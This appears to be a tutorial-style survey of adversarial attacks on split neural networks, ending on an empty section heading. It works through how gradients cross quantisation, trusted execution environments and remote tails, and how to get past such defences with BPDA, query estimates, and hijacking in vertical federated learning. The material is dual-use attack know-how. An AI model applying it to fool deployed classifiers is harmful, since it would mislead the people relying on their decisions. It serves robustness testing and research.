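# Adversarial attacks on split neural networks when gradients cannot cross the split

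## Split networks and how gradient attacks work

A split neural network runs its layers on more than one machine. The first layers usually run on the phone, camera or sensor that collects the data. That device sends a block of numbers to a second machine, which runs the remaining layers and produces the output, such as the name of the object in a picture. An adversarial attack changes a network's input slightly to make the output wrong. On images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. In most of these attacks, the attacker calculates the gradient, which is how the network's error would respond to a small change in each input value, and then moves every value in the direction that raises the error. In a split network, this calculation has to pass from one machine to the other, which is sometimes impossible.

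The part of the network before the division is the head, h, and the part after it is the tail, g. The layer boundary between them is the split point. The numbers that the head outputs and the tail receives form the intermediate representation, z. For an input x,

z = h(x) and f(x) = g(z) = g(h(x)).

Authors also call the two parts edge and cloud, mobile and local, or client and server. *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications* (Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia, 2021) describes the simplest version, in which the head is the first ℓ layers of an L-layer network, the tail is the remaining L − ℓ layers, and the weights are unchanged.

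A split network computes the same function as the original if the weights and the order of the layers stay the same, as Li, Zhang and Au point out in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026). Any altered image that fools the original network therefore also fools the split one, so splitting can at most make such images harder to find.

### Reasons for splitting a network

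Networks are usually split because of their computing load. Matsubara and colleagues give the example of EfficientDet-D7, an object detector with 52 million parameters, which takes seconds to run even on small embedded boards with a graphics processor. Running such a network continuously also drains a battery. Sending the raw image to a server avoids both problems but needs a good connection, and LoRa, a long-range radio technology for sensors, carries at most 37.5 kilobits per second.

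Splitting a network does not save bandwidth by itself. Many networks expand their data in the first layers, so z can be larger than x, and *Unsupervised Head Network Personalization for Split Computing via Federated Learning* (2026) warns that just cutting an existing model in two can make the whole process slower. Designers therefore often add a bottleneck, a narrow layer at the split point, and may also quantise z, storing each number in only a few bits. A bottleneck changes the network, so the equivalence above no longer holds. Quantisation also obstructs gradients, even if the designer did not intend it as a defence.

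Privacy is another reason to split a network, since the raw photograph or recording stays on the device. A clause on 5G networks, iTecSpec's *6.40 AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, states the intention to move the computation-heavy parts to the network and keep the privacy-sensitive and delay-sensitive parts on the device. The protection is partial, because z still carries a good deal of information about x. According to *What Your Features Reveal* (2025), this information might be exploited by someone who intercepts the transmission or by a cloud operator who analyses z beyond the agreed task. Li and colleagues protect z by encrypting it and having the servers compute on the encrypted numbers. This takes about 1,033 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

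A company may also want to keep its weights away from customers. Li and colleagues let the model's owner cap the fraction of the parameters that the device stores. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (Okada and Nishio, 2026) goes further and assumes that the user can inspect neither part of the network, as when a vendor ships it as a proprietary binary, offers it through a restricted interface or builds it into a hardware accelerator.

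Special hardware can split a neural network within a single machine. Some layers may run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. Others may run on an analogue chip that performs one operation with light or electric current. The mathematics is the same as for a split between two connected machines.

### The sign attack and its repeated form

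An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to the input, or to z, that an attacker chooses to make the network misclassify. The budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, usually to each pixel. A typical ε in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is 0.031 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is 8 of 256 brightness levels.

Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is for an input x with true label y. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a one-step method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

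x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x).

The gradient ∂L/∂x has one entry per input value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with that value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero entry changes by the full ε.

This crude step works because networks behave almost linearly over short distances. For a linear score with weights w, the sign step shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and no other perturbation within the budget shifts it further. With n inputs and an average absolute weight m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That budget is large, a quarter of the brightness range, but a person can still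 read the altered digits.

When the loss curves, one long step may overshoot, and the usual remedy is to take many short ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∂L/∂x) ),

with the gradient taken afresh at xₜ. The step size α is smaller than the budget, and Π moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture rests on experiments with two small image sets, and it covers only attackers who have a correct gradient.

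Their results also give some idea of how much the gradient helps an attacker. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand attack and measured its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy was 46% against the strongest gradient attacks and above 64% against transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes perturbations on a different network and applies them to the target. Losing the gradient therefore hampered the attacker, but the network still misclassified up to 36% of the images.

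### The gradient at the split point

In a split network the gradient with respect to the input is a product of two factors:

∂L/∂x = Jᵀ · ∂L/∂z.

J is the Jacobian of the head, the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x, with one row for each element of z and one column for each element of x. Jᵀ is its transpose, with the rows and columns swapped. ∂L/∂z comes from the tail and measures how the loss changes with each element of z. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, starts at the loss, works back through the tail to ∂L/∂z, and then multiplies by Jᵀ to go back through the head. Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, write the same chain rule as a sum over the operations that the input feeds.

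A network small enough to work by hand shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs, two intermediate numbers and one score:

- Head: z = Wx, with W = [[2, −1], [1, 1]], so z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂.
- Tail: s = z₁ − 0.5z₂. The class is A if s is at least 0, and B otherwise.

For x = (0.6, 0.4) the head gives z = (0.8, 1.0) and the tail gives s = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the class is A. The derivative of s with respect to z is (1, −0.5), and the Jacobian of the head is W itself. Multiplying by the transpose gives

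∂s/∂x = (2·1 + 1·(−0.5), −1·1 + 1·(−0.5)) = (1.5, −1.5).

To get class B, an attacker must lower s by subtracting ε from x₁ and adding ε to x₂. The score becomes 0.3 − 3ε, where 3 is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the rule for linear scores. The class flips once ε exceeds 0.1. With a budget of 0.12 and steps of 0.04, PGD lowers the score to 0.18, then 0.06, then −0.06, where x = (0.48, 0.52). A fourth step would take both inputs outside the budget, and the projection would return them to the same point.

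The direction of the change matters. If the attacker raises or lowers both inputs by the same amount, s stays at 0.3, however large the change. With two inputs, an attacker can try all four combinations of signs, but an image has thousands of values, so there are too many combinations to try.

An attacker needs both factors to compute the input gradient. Suppose the attacker holds only the tail and knows that ∂s/∂z is (1, −0.5). If the head had the same two rows in the opposite order, the input gradient would be (0, 1.5), and the step that flipped the class above would raise the score. An attacker who holds only the head knows that the input gradient has the form (2a + b, b − a), but its signs depend on the unknown tail weights a and b.

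### Three ways the product breaks

**The derivative is zero or undefined.** Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero between the steps and undefined at them. The same is true of nearest-codeword lookup, which replaces z with the closest entry in a fixed list. If such an operation sits at the split point, backpropagation gives the head a gradient of zero, the sign of zero is zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. This happens even if the attacker has the complete code. A tester may then conclude that the network is robust, although a slightly larger change in the right direction could still move z across a step. Athalye and colleagues call gradients that are nonexistent or incorrect in this way shattered gradients, and often work around them by using a differentiable substitute on the backward pass (BPDA).

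**A correct, useful gradient exists, but the attacker cannot access it.** The tail may run on another party's server, or the first layers may run in a TEE. Queyrut and colleagues note that the owner of a device can read a gradient from memory or recompute it from weights and activations, so hiding only the gradient does not protect it. Hiding only a middle layer is also useless if the device must still pass correct gradients to the layers nearer the input, because those gradients are in unprotected memory.

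Sometimes the client receives the missing factor as part of the protocol. Okada and Nishio train a small correction module on the client while both parts of the network stay fixed. In each round, the server computes the gradient of the loss at the representation it received and sends that gradient back. A client that could also differentiate the head would then have both factors.

**The parameters that define the derivative are unknown.** The clearest case is the optical co-processor that *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues, 2021) puts in the middle of an image classifier. It multiplies its input by a random matrix U and measures the squared magnitude of the result. Light scattering in a physical material fixes the entries of U, and nobody knows their values. Even the designers cannot backpropagate through the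 device, so they had to train the layers below it with a substitute signal. The device also accepts only binary inputs, and the step that converts inputs to binary has no useful derivative.

Cappelli and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that offers the device, estimate that an attacker with direct access could measure an unknown matrix with about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs to within 32% in 72 minutes and to within 8% in 19 hours. Larger matrices take longer, and the operator can change the matrix before the measurement is complete. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) summarises results on analogue memory chips that are less favourable to the defender. The chips gave substantial protection against attackers who did not know about them, but much of that protection disappeared once the attacker could run attacks on the hardware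 itself.

Ordinary digital weights can be even easier to replace. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) studied a server that holds the tail during training and knows the architecture of the client's head but not its weights. The server could recover the client's inputs and build a head that behaved similarly.

A remote server usually conceals both its computation and its weights, so one system can present more than one of these obstacles. Each still calls for different work. If the obstacle is a known staircase function, the attacker needs a better approximation of it. If the computation is concealed, the attacker looks for a leak or a message that contains the gradient. If the parameters are unknown, the attacker looks for measurements from which to estimate them.

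### What the attacker may hold

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. In a split network, both depend largely on which part of the network the attacker holds. The owner of a phone holds the head, and the operator of a server holds the tail. Li and colleagues split the network into three parts, across a device, a nearby edge server and a distant cloud. In that arrangement, an attacker may hold only the middle part. The gradient is then a product of three factors, and that attacker can compute only one of them.

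Published attacks start from several of these positions. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has only the head. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) places the attacker on the link, where they add a perturbation δ to z to make g(z + δ) produce a wrong output. A perturbation budget means something different for z than for an image, because the numbers in z, unlike pixels, have no fixed range.

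The table covers each combination of position and obstacle. A surrogate is a model that the attacker trains or borrows to stand in for a part they cannot see.

| Attacker holds | Derivative zero or undefined at the split | Derivative computed out of sight | Parameters unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Has J up to the rounding step; needs a stand-in for that step and a gradient from the tail | Has J; lacks ∂L/∂z unless the server sends it back | Has J; needs a surrogate tail |
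| Middle | Can differentiate its own layers; needs stand-ins at the boundaries and both outer factors | Has one factor of three; may see others if gradients pass through | Needs surrogates on both sides |
| Tail | Has ∂L/∂z; the rounding step stops it from reaching x | Has ∂L/∂z; lacks J | Has ∂L/∂z; can try to rebuild the head, as Erdoğan and colleagues did |
| Data in transit | Can read the codes and swap one for another; has no gradient | Can alter z; lacks ∂L/∂z unless gradients travel on the same link | Can alter z; needs a surrogate tail to choose a direction |
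| Only answers to queries | Small probes may leave the answer unchanged | No additional obstacle | No additional obstacle |

Only the first column applies to a tester who holds every part in ordinary software. The bottom row is a problem for a defender who relies on concealment. Queyrut and colleagues say their shielding offers no defence against attackers who use only the model's answers, since those attackers don't need the concealed values.

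In the small network, suppose a service returns the score s for any input. The attacker submits (0.6, 0.4) and gets 0.3, submits (0.61, 0.4) and gets 0.315, and submits (0.6, 0.41) and gets 0.285. Dividing each change by 0.01 gives 1.5 and −1.5, the exact gradient, without any knowledge of W or of the tail. If the service returns only the class, all three answers are A, and the attacker can't compute the gradient from them. Attacking an image takes far more queries, but the number is feasible. Cappelli and colleagues allowed 15,000 queries per image, and within that limit the strongest query attack they tried succeeded on every image they gave to an undefended network.

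## Getting a usable gradient past the split

An attacker who can run every part of a split network may still get a gradient of zero because of a step such as rounding at the split point. They can then replace that step with a differentiable function when computing the gradient. An attacker who cannot run the tail has to estimate the gradient from the tail's outputs. Both methods give only an approximate gradient, but that is often good enough because the sign attack uses only the signs of the gradient and still works if some of them are wrong.

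### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Let q be the blocked step between the head and the tail, so that the network computes g(q(h(x))). Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, needs a stand-in q̃, a differentiable function whose output is close to that of q. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Run the true network on the current input xₜ. This gives z = h(xₜ), then q(z), then the loss L.
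2. Backpropagate from the loss through the tail to get v = ∂L/∂q(z).
3. Multiply v by the transposed Jacobian of q̃, evaluated at z.
4. Multiply the result by Jᵀ, the transposed Jacobian of the head, evaluated at xₜ.
5. Take one PGD step, using the result as the gradient.
6. Run the true network on the new input and stop if the class has changed.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so step 3 leaves v as it was, giving what is called the straight-through gradient. This method takes very little code and suits any operation whose output resembles its input, such as rounding, compression or noise removal. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a toolbox for testing robustness, with a wrapper that keeps the blocked component's forward pass and lets the tester supply either a stand-in function or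 the replacement backward pass itself.

If the identity is a poor match for the blocked step, the attacker can train a differentiable network to imitate that step. They run the step on many inputs, record the outputs and fit the network to the pairs. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested both options on classifiers that compress each image before classifying it, using a U-Net (an image-to-image network) to imitate the compressor. The two strongest attacks in the comparison were the U-Net attack and PGD through the compressor's own gradient. The identity can therefore be the weaker choice even when the compressed image looks much like the original.

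A stand-in for the blocked step can match it too closely to give a useful gradient. For example, rounding can be approximated by a smooth curve that rises steeply at each jump and stays nearly level in between. Making the rises steeper brings the curve closer to the true outputs, but it also brings the derivative closer to zero almost everywhere, and an exact match would be as useless as rounding itself. The stand-in therefore has to follow the overall trend of the blocked step and ignore its fine detail.

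The forward pass keeps the true function for two reasons. The tail's gradient depends on its input, so v should be computed from the real q(z). The attacker also has to know whether the real network misclassifies the new input, and a stand-in network may classify it differently. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely against one published defence and was many times less effective against another.

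BPDA's gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often takes more iterations than ordinary PGD. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which tests a defence that cleans an image before classifying it, ran the straight-through attack with 20 and with 200 steps for this reason. The cleaning process is random, which BPDA alone does not deal with, so one version of the attack fixed the random seed for both defender and attacker, and another averaged the gradient over several independent runs.

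### The small network with rounding

Suppose the small network from the previous section rounds each element of z to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before the tail receives it. For x = (0.6, 0.4) the head still gives z = (0.8, 1.0), which rounds to (1.0, 1.0). The score is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the class is A. The true gradient is zero, so FGSM and PGD return the input unchanged.

The straight-through gradient ignores the rounding on the way back, so it is (1.5, −1.5), exactly as before, and the attacker again lowers x₁ and raises x₂. With steps of 0.05 and a budget of 0.2, z₂ stays at 1.0 and the other values change as follows:

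| Change to each input | z₁ before rounding | z₁ after rounding | Score without rounding | Score with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.5 |

The class flips to B at 0.2. The rounded score does not change between the first step and the third, so a tester who stops when the loss levels off would miss the flip.

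The attack can fail if the identity replaces rounding on the forward pass too, because the attacker is then attacking the unrounded network. In the same example, PGD with steps of 0.04 stops at (0.48, 0.52), where the unrounded score is −0.06. On the real network, z₁ is 0.44, which rounds to 0.5, so the score is 0 and the class is still A.

Rounding also moves the boundary between the classes. The attacker can flip this input either by pushing z₁ below 0.25 or by raising z₂ to 1.25 while pushing z₁ below 0.75. The first requires 0.8 − 3ε < 0.25, so ε must exceed about 0.183, and the second takes the same budget. Without rounding, any ε above 0.1 was enough. Rounding therefore gives this input some real protection, because the attacker needs nearly twice the budget. Some of the apparent protection is false, though, because plain PGD fails at every budget, and a test that uses only plain PGD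 cannot separate the real protection from the false.

For other inputs, rounding moves the boundary so that the class changes without any attack. The input (0.68, 0.62) gives z = (0.74, 1.3) and an unrounded score of 0.09, so its class is A. Rounding changes z to (0.5, 1.5) and the score to −0.25, so the class becomes B.

### What BPDA did to published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. Four of the attacks used BPDA. The other three used different methods, chiefly averaging the gradient over the defence's random choices.

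For two of the attacked transformations, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, the identity was enough as a stand-in. Bit-depth reduction is the same operation as quantising z, applied to pixels. The paper that proposed these two transformations and three others had reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest of the five. That accuracy fell to 0% under attack.

Thermometer encoding required a different stand-in. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones followed by zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The identity function cannot replace it because one number goes in and ten come out, so the attackers replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The defence's designers had tested it with their own attack, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA left 0% at that budget and 1% at half of it. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training,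 in which the network learns from attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy. Those images came from their own weaker attack and did not prepare the network well for BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves roughly 50%.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to redraw an image so that it looks more like ordinary images. Its designers argued that nobody could attack it end to end, because the gradient vanished in the long computation and took too much computation to calculate. They claimed 46% accuracy. BPDA avoided calculating that gradient and reduced accuracy to 9%. It was only partly successful against Defense-GAN, a similar defense tested on handwritten digits, where the attack worked on 45% of images.

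These results are from 2018, and most of the steps that blocked gradients came before the first layer. The chain rule is the same wherever the step is, but a step in the middle of a network may change its input far more than JPEG compression changes a photograph.

### Stand-ins inside the network

Neural audio codecs also have a step that gradients cannot cross. A codec compresses speech with an encoder, which acts as the head, and rebuilds it with a decoder. Many codecs use residual vector quantisation between the two. A first codebook replaces the encoder's output with its nearest entry, a second does the same to the remaining error, and so on. The decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) points out that backpropagation needs a substitute for this step too. Using only a few codebooks suppresses fine variations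 in the signal, and adding more reduces the quantisation error.

The same error affects the straight-through gradient. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025) defines the straight-through error as the quantised representation minus the unquantised one, and identifies it as a source of bias in training. In the small network it is (0.2, 0) for the starting input. With many codebooks the error is small, so the identity should approximate the quantiser well. With few codebooks, the tail's gradient is computed at a point some distance from the head's output, so the approximation is worse, and the quantiser also begins to erase small perturbations.

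The identity also cannot replace a step whose input and output have different shapes. For example, a device may send only the number of the chosen entry, say 417, in place of a vector, and the tail then looks it up. The attacker can avoid this mismatch by treating the choice of entry and the lookup as a single step, which takes in a vector and returns one of the same length.

In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025), the obstacle is an optimisation loop that runs before the classifier. The loop is differentiable, but its gradients shrink towards zero as they pass back through its many iterations. The attack replaced the loop with the identity on the backward pass and ran from five random starting points on two sets of small greyscale images. It found working perturbations that attacks using the ordinary gradient had missed, and the paper concludes that the loop mainly hides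 the adversarial direction without removing it.

In other networks, BPDA makes little difference. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) studies layers that apply soft-thresholding, which shrinks every value towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero. Replacing its derivative with the identity left robust accuracy about the same as under the standard attack. This suggests that the robustness does not come from a blocked gradient, although a poor substitute for the derivative would produce the same result. The paper therefore also compared its gradients with numerical ones, estimated from small changes to the input, and found almost no difference. This comparison can reveal incorrect gradients, but it cannot show whether correct ones are useful to an attacker. On a staircase function, for example, the computed gradient and a numerical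 one from small changes agree because both are zero.

BPDA also requires the attacker to run the blocked step forwards and differentiate the tail. It works badly if the attacker does not know the blocked step's parameters, which is why simple stand-ins have failed against optical layers and layers inside a TEE. If the tail runs on someone else's server, the attacker has no v to pass back.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

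If the server returns a score or a set of class probabilities, the attacker can measure the gradient. The simplest way is to change one input value at a time, as in the small network of the previous section. This takes d + 1 queries for d input values. *Prior Convictions* (2018) gives the example of Inception v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values. A single gradient would take 268,204 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

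Random directions make it possible to stop earlier. Let g now stand for the true gradient of the loss at x, and let u be a vector of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution. If σ is small, then

L(x + σu) − L(x) ≈ σ(u · g).

Each probe therefore reveals how much of the gradient lies along u. Multiplying this amount by u and averaging over n probes gives the estimate

ĝ = (1/n) Σ uⱼ · [L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x)] / σ ≈ (1/n) Σ uⱼ(uⱼ · g).

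The average of uuᵀ over many draws is the identity matrix, so the average of ĝ is g. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) adapts the idea to attacks on text and gives both this formula and the one for single coordinates.

With few probes, ĝ is mostly noise. One way to measure this is the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. One term of the sum has an expected squared length of (d + 2)|g|², and the product of two different terms averages |g|². Adding these up and dividing by n² gives ĝ an expected squared length of |g|²(n + d + 1)/n. The part of ĝ that lies along g has average length |g|, so the cosine is about

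√( n / (n + d + 1) ).

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 dimensions. With 1,000 probes, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.08. With the same number of probes and d = 4,096, it would be about 0.44.

If all entries of the gradient are about the same size, a cosine of 0.08 means that roughly 53% of the signs are correct, compared with 50% from guessing. On a linear score, one sign step then achieves about 6.5% of the shift that the true gradient would produce. That may be enough against an undefended network, and the attacker can take further steps with fresh probes. Against a more robust network, or with a limit of a few hundred queries, the estimate can be too weak to use.

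If the representation is rounded, a probe can be too small to change the output. Suppose a service returns the small network's rounded score for any input. The quickest way across a rounding step is to lower x₁ and raise x₂ by the same amount, which lowers z₁ by three times that amount. Since z₁ has to fall from 0.8 to 0.75, each input has to change by about 0.017. If neither input changes by more than that, every probe returns 0.5 and the gradient estimate is zero. More queries of this size do not help, because they all return the same number.

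Larger probes help. Changing x₁ by 0.1 in each direction gives scores of 0.5 and 0, so the estimated slope is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The same probes on x₂ give −2.5. These estimates are larger in magnitude than the straight-through gradient of (1.5, −1.5), but they have the same signs, which are all a sign attack needs. This works without a stand-in because a large probe measures the average slope across several steps of the staircase. If the probe is too large, it reflects the network's behaviour far from the input, and the signs may be wrong. A tester who gets a zero estimate should repeat the measurement with several probe sizes before drawing a conclusion.

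### Attacks without a gradient

Some query attacks do not estimate a gradient. They try a change and keep it only if the score moves the right way. Square Attack picks a random square in the image, shifts each colour channel inside it to the edge of the budget and keeps the result if the loss rises. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on. *GenAttack* (2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered images and combines the most successful ones. Both methods work on networks that have no derivative, and both make changes large enough to cross rounding steps, so they are useful for checking a BPDA result.

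*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a method that detects adversarial images from inconsistencies between a network's layers. One component of the detector blocks gradients, so the main attack used BPDA on that component. As a check, the paper then ran SimBA with 1,000 queries per image. SimBA tries one random direction at a time and keeps any change that lowers the probability of the correct class. It attacked only the classifier's output, so it checked the classification path and not the detector.

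Decision-based attacks need only the class that the network outputs. The attacker starts from an input that the network assigns to the wrong class and moves it towards the original image while the class stays wrong. Suppose the attacker of the rounded network knows that (0.4, 0.6) gives class B. Halving the distance to (0.6, 0.4) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is class A, so the boundary lies between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6). Three more halvings place the flipping budget along this line between 0.175 and 0.1875, and the true value is about 0.183. For an image, the attacker also has to search for a better line, which they can do by making random changes near the boundary and recording which ones change the class.

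The attack takes more work when the service returns less information. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) describes earlier work that adapted the random-direction estimate to three restricted settings: a limit on queries, a service that returns only part of its output, and one that returns only a label. None of these methods work if the service returns nothing to the attacker.

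### Known head, queried tail

An attacker who holds the head knows J exactly and lacks only ∂L/∂z. They can send altered versions of z to the server, estimate ∂L/∂z from the answers, and multiply the estimate by Jᵀ. This hybrid method uses no queries on the part the attacker already knows. The d in the cosine formula becomes the size of z, so 1,000 probes give a cosine of 0.44 when z has 4,096 numbers, compared with 0.08 when probing the image itself.

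The hybrid also gets past rounding in the small network. Suppose the device does the rounding and the server accepts any multiple of 0.5. The attacker changes z₁ from 1.0 to 0.5, and the score falls from 0.5 to 0. They then restore z₁ and change z₂ from 1.0 to 1.5, and the score falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Dividing each change in score by the change in z gives (1, −0.5), the tail's exact gradient. Passing this straight through the rounding and multiplying by the transpose of W gives (1.5, −1.5). This takes three queries, including one for the unaltered z. The attacker doesn't have to guess a probe size, because 0.5 is the smallest change the server can receive.

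An attacker who can send any z might attack the tail directly. The input gradient is still useful to an attacker who wants a picture or recording that fools other people's devices. They can develop the picture or recording on their own copy of the head, then present it to a device whose traffic they cannot alter.

The saving depends on where the network is split. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, first expands its data and only later compresses it. It has four main stages of layers, followed by a step that averages over the whole image.

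| What the attacker probes | Numbers to estimate | Cosine with 1,000 probes |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 150,528 | 0.08 |
| z after the first stage | 802,816 | 0.04 |
| z after the second stage | 401,408 | 0.05 |
| z after the third stage | 200,704 | 0.07 |
| z after the fourth stage | 100,352 | 0.10 |
| z after averaging | 2,048 | 0.57 |

With an early split, z is larger than the image, so the hybrid is no better than probing the image directly. The hybrid helps with a late split or a bottleneck. A bottleneck added to save bandwidth also lets an attacker estimate the tail's gradient with fewer probes. The table's cosines for z measure the accuracy of ∂L/∂z. Multiplying by Jᵀ stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the input gradient may be somewhat more or less accurate than those cosines indicate.

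*Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) uses the same product to attack a network that is not split. It takes the first layers of a publicly available network as h, computes their Jacobian exactly, and treats everything after them as a black box to be sampled. The target accepts only images, so the attack must alter the image to change z, and its h only approximates the target's first layers. But the owner of a split device has the real head and can often send z directly.

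An attacker could estimate both factors by queries and multiply the results, but *Desirable Companion for Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) warns that this adds extra variance. The paper trains a network whose parts are all black boxes, and it estimates the derivative of the whole chain at once instead. The hybrid avoids the extra variance because one of its factors is exact.

### Vertical federated learning

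In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different information about the same people and train a joint model without sharing that information. A bank may know a customer's loans and savings, and a financial company may know their investments. Each party runs its own head on its own data. A server joins the resulting representations and runs the tail, which might decide whether the customer gets a loan. A dishonest party therefore knows only its own head. During training, each party receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its own representation. It no longer receives this gradient once the model is in service, so an attacker then has to use queries or a surrogate.

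Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, looked for inputs that let one party dictate the joint answer whatever data the others supply. They estimated gradients from the joint model's outputs. An ordinary adversarial input usually stops working when the other party's data change. Universal perturbations, single fixed changes meant to fool a network on most inputs, fooled the model about 90% of the time on handwritten digits, but none of the resulting inputs passed the 95% threshold for dominating the other party. Of the inputs made specifically to dominate, 33.9% passed it. The attack assumes that the dishonest party can supply a small set of samples for the other side to use as its inputs, which may be hard to arrange in practice.

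In *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker worked directly on its own representation, which had only 16 numbers. Measuring the whole gradient with a probe on either side of each number takes 32 queries. The attack changed one randomly chosen number at a time and stopped after 300 iterations. It had no perturbation budget because the attacker replaced the entire representation. Customers may be allowed only one loan application, so the attacker prepared a replacement in advance that would work for any customer of a given class.

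With more than 30% of the data, the attacker obtained the desired answer almost 99% of the time on company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews. Images were harder to attack. An attacker with half of each CIFAR-10 picture succeeded nearly 60% of the time, and on facial expressions the success rate reached 99% only when the attacker held 90% of the picture. The attacker raised the CIFAR-10 rate to over 90% by also interfering with training, adding a fixed pattern to the representations of 1% of the samples in the target class.

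Qiu and colleagues also found that changing a single number slightly often had almost no effect on the output, so they scaled up gradient estimates that were too small. This works if the estimate has the right sign. If the representation is rounded and the estimate is exactly zero, scaling it does nothing, and the attacker needs to make a larger change to the number.

An outsider on the network link can carry out a similar attack. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, assumed an attacker who can read, alter and resend the messages of a few parties but knows neither the tail nor the other parties' data. Changes were limited to a share of the intercepted values' range, 30% in most tests. The attacker estimated the gradient from random directions, using up to 2,000 queries per sample. It also had to choose which links to tamper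 with, such as three out of 28, which gives 3,276 combinations. It tried different combinations and gradually concentrated on those that had worked best.

On six data sets, this attack produced the attacker's chosen answer for 38% to 99% of samples, and success rose with the number of queries. The strongest defence tested was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal representations, which the server ran before the tail. At a budget of 10%, it cut the success of attacks that sought any wrong answer by 35% to 72%. The 2,000 queries are possible only because the system allows repeated requests for the same sample in case a transmission fails. A server that answered only once per sample would prevent this form of the attack.

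Without returned outputs, the attacker needs labels. Qiu and colleagues treat an attacker with neither as unable to attack. An attacker who knows the labels for about 1% of the samples can train a surrogate tail on their own data and use its gradient. The surrogate does not account for the other parties' contribution, so a replacement that works on it may be too weak for the real tail.

*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a party that behaves honestly during training. Once the model is in service, the party adds fixed noise, computed in advance on a surrogate tail, to its data and its head. The joint model's accuracy fell by 34.49% on average. Existing detectors, which check for unusual statistics in the representations, caught only 29.28% of the altered representations.

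Huang and colleagues propose a way to detect tampering without recognising a perturbation. The dishonest party's own TEE and the coordinating server recompute a random selection of that party's results from data and weights whose integrity they have verified, and any mismatch exposes the tampering. If 5.4% of results are false, a random selection of 166 has a 99.99% chance of containing at least one of them. An attacker who wants to change only a few results, perhaps a single important loan decision, can stay below that rate.

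## Why a perturbation made for the whole network can fail on a part

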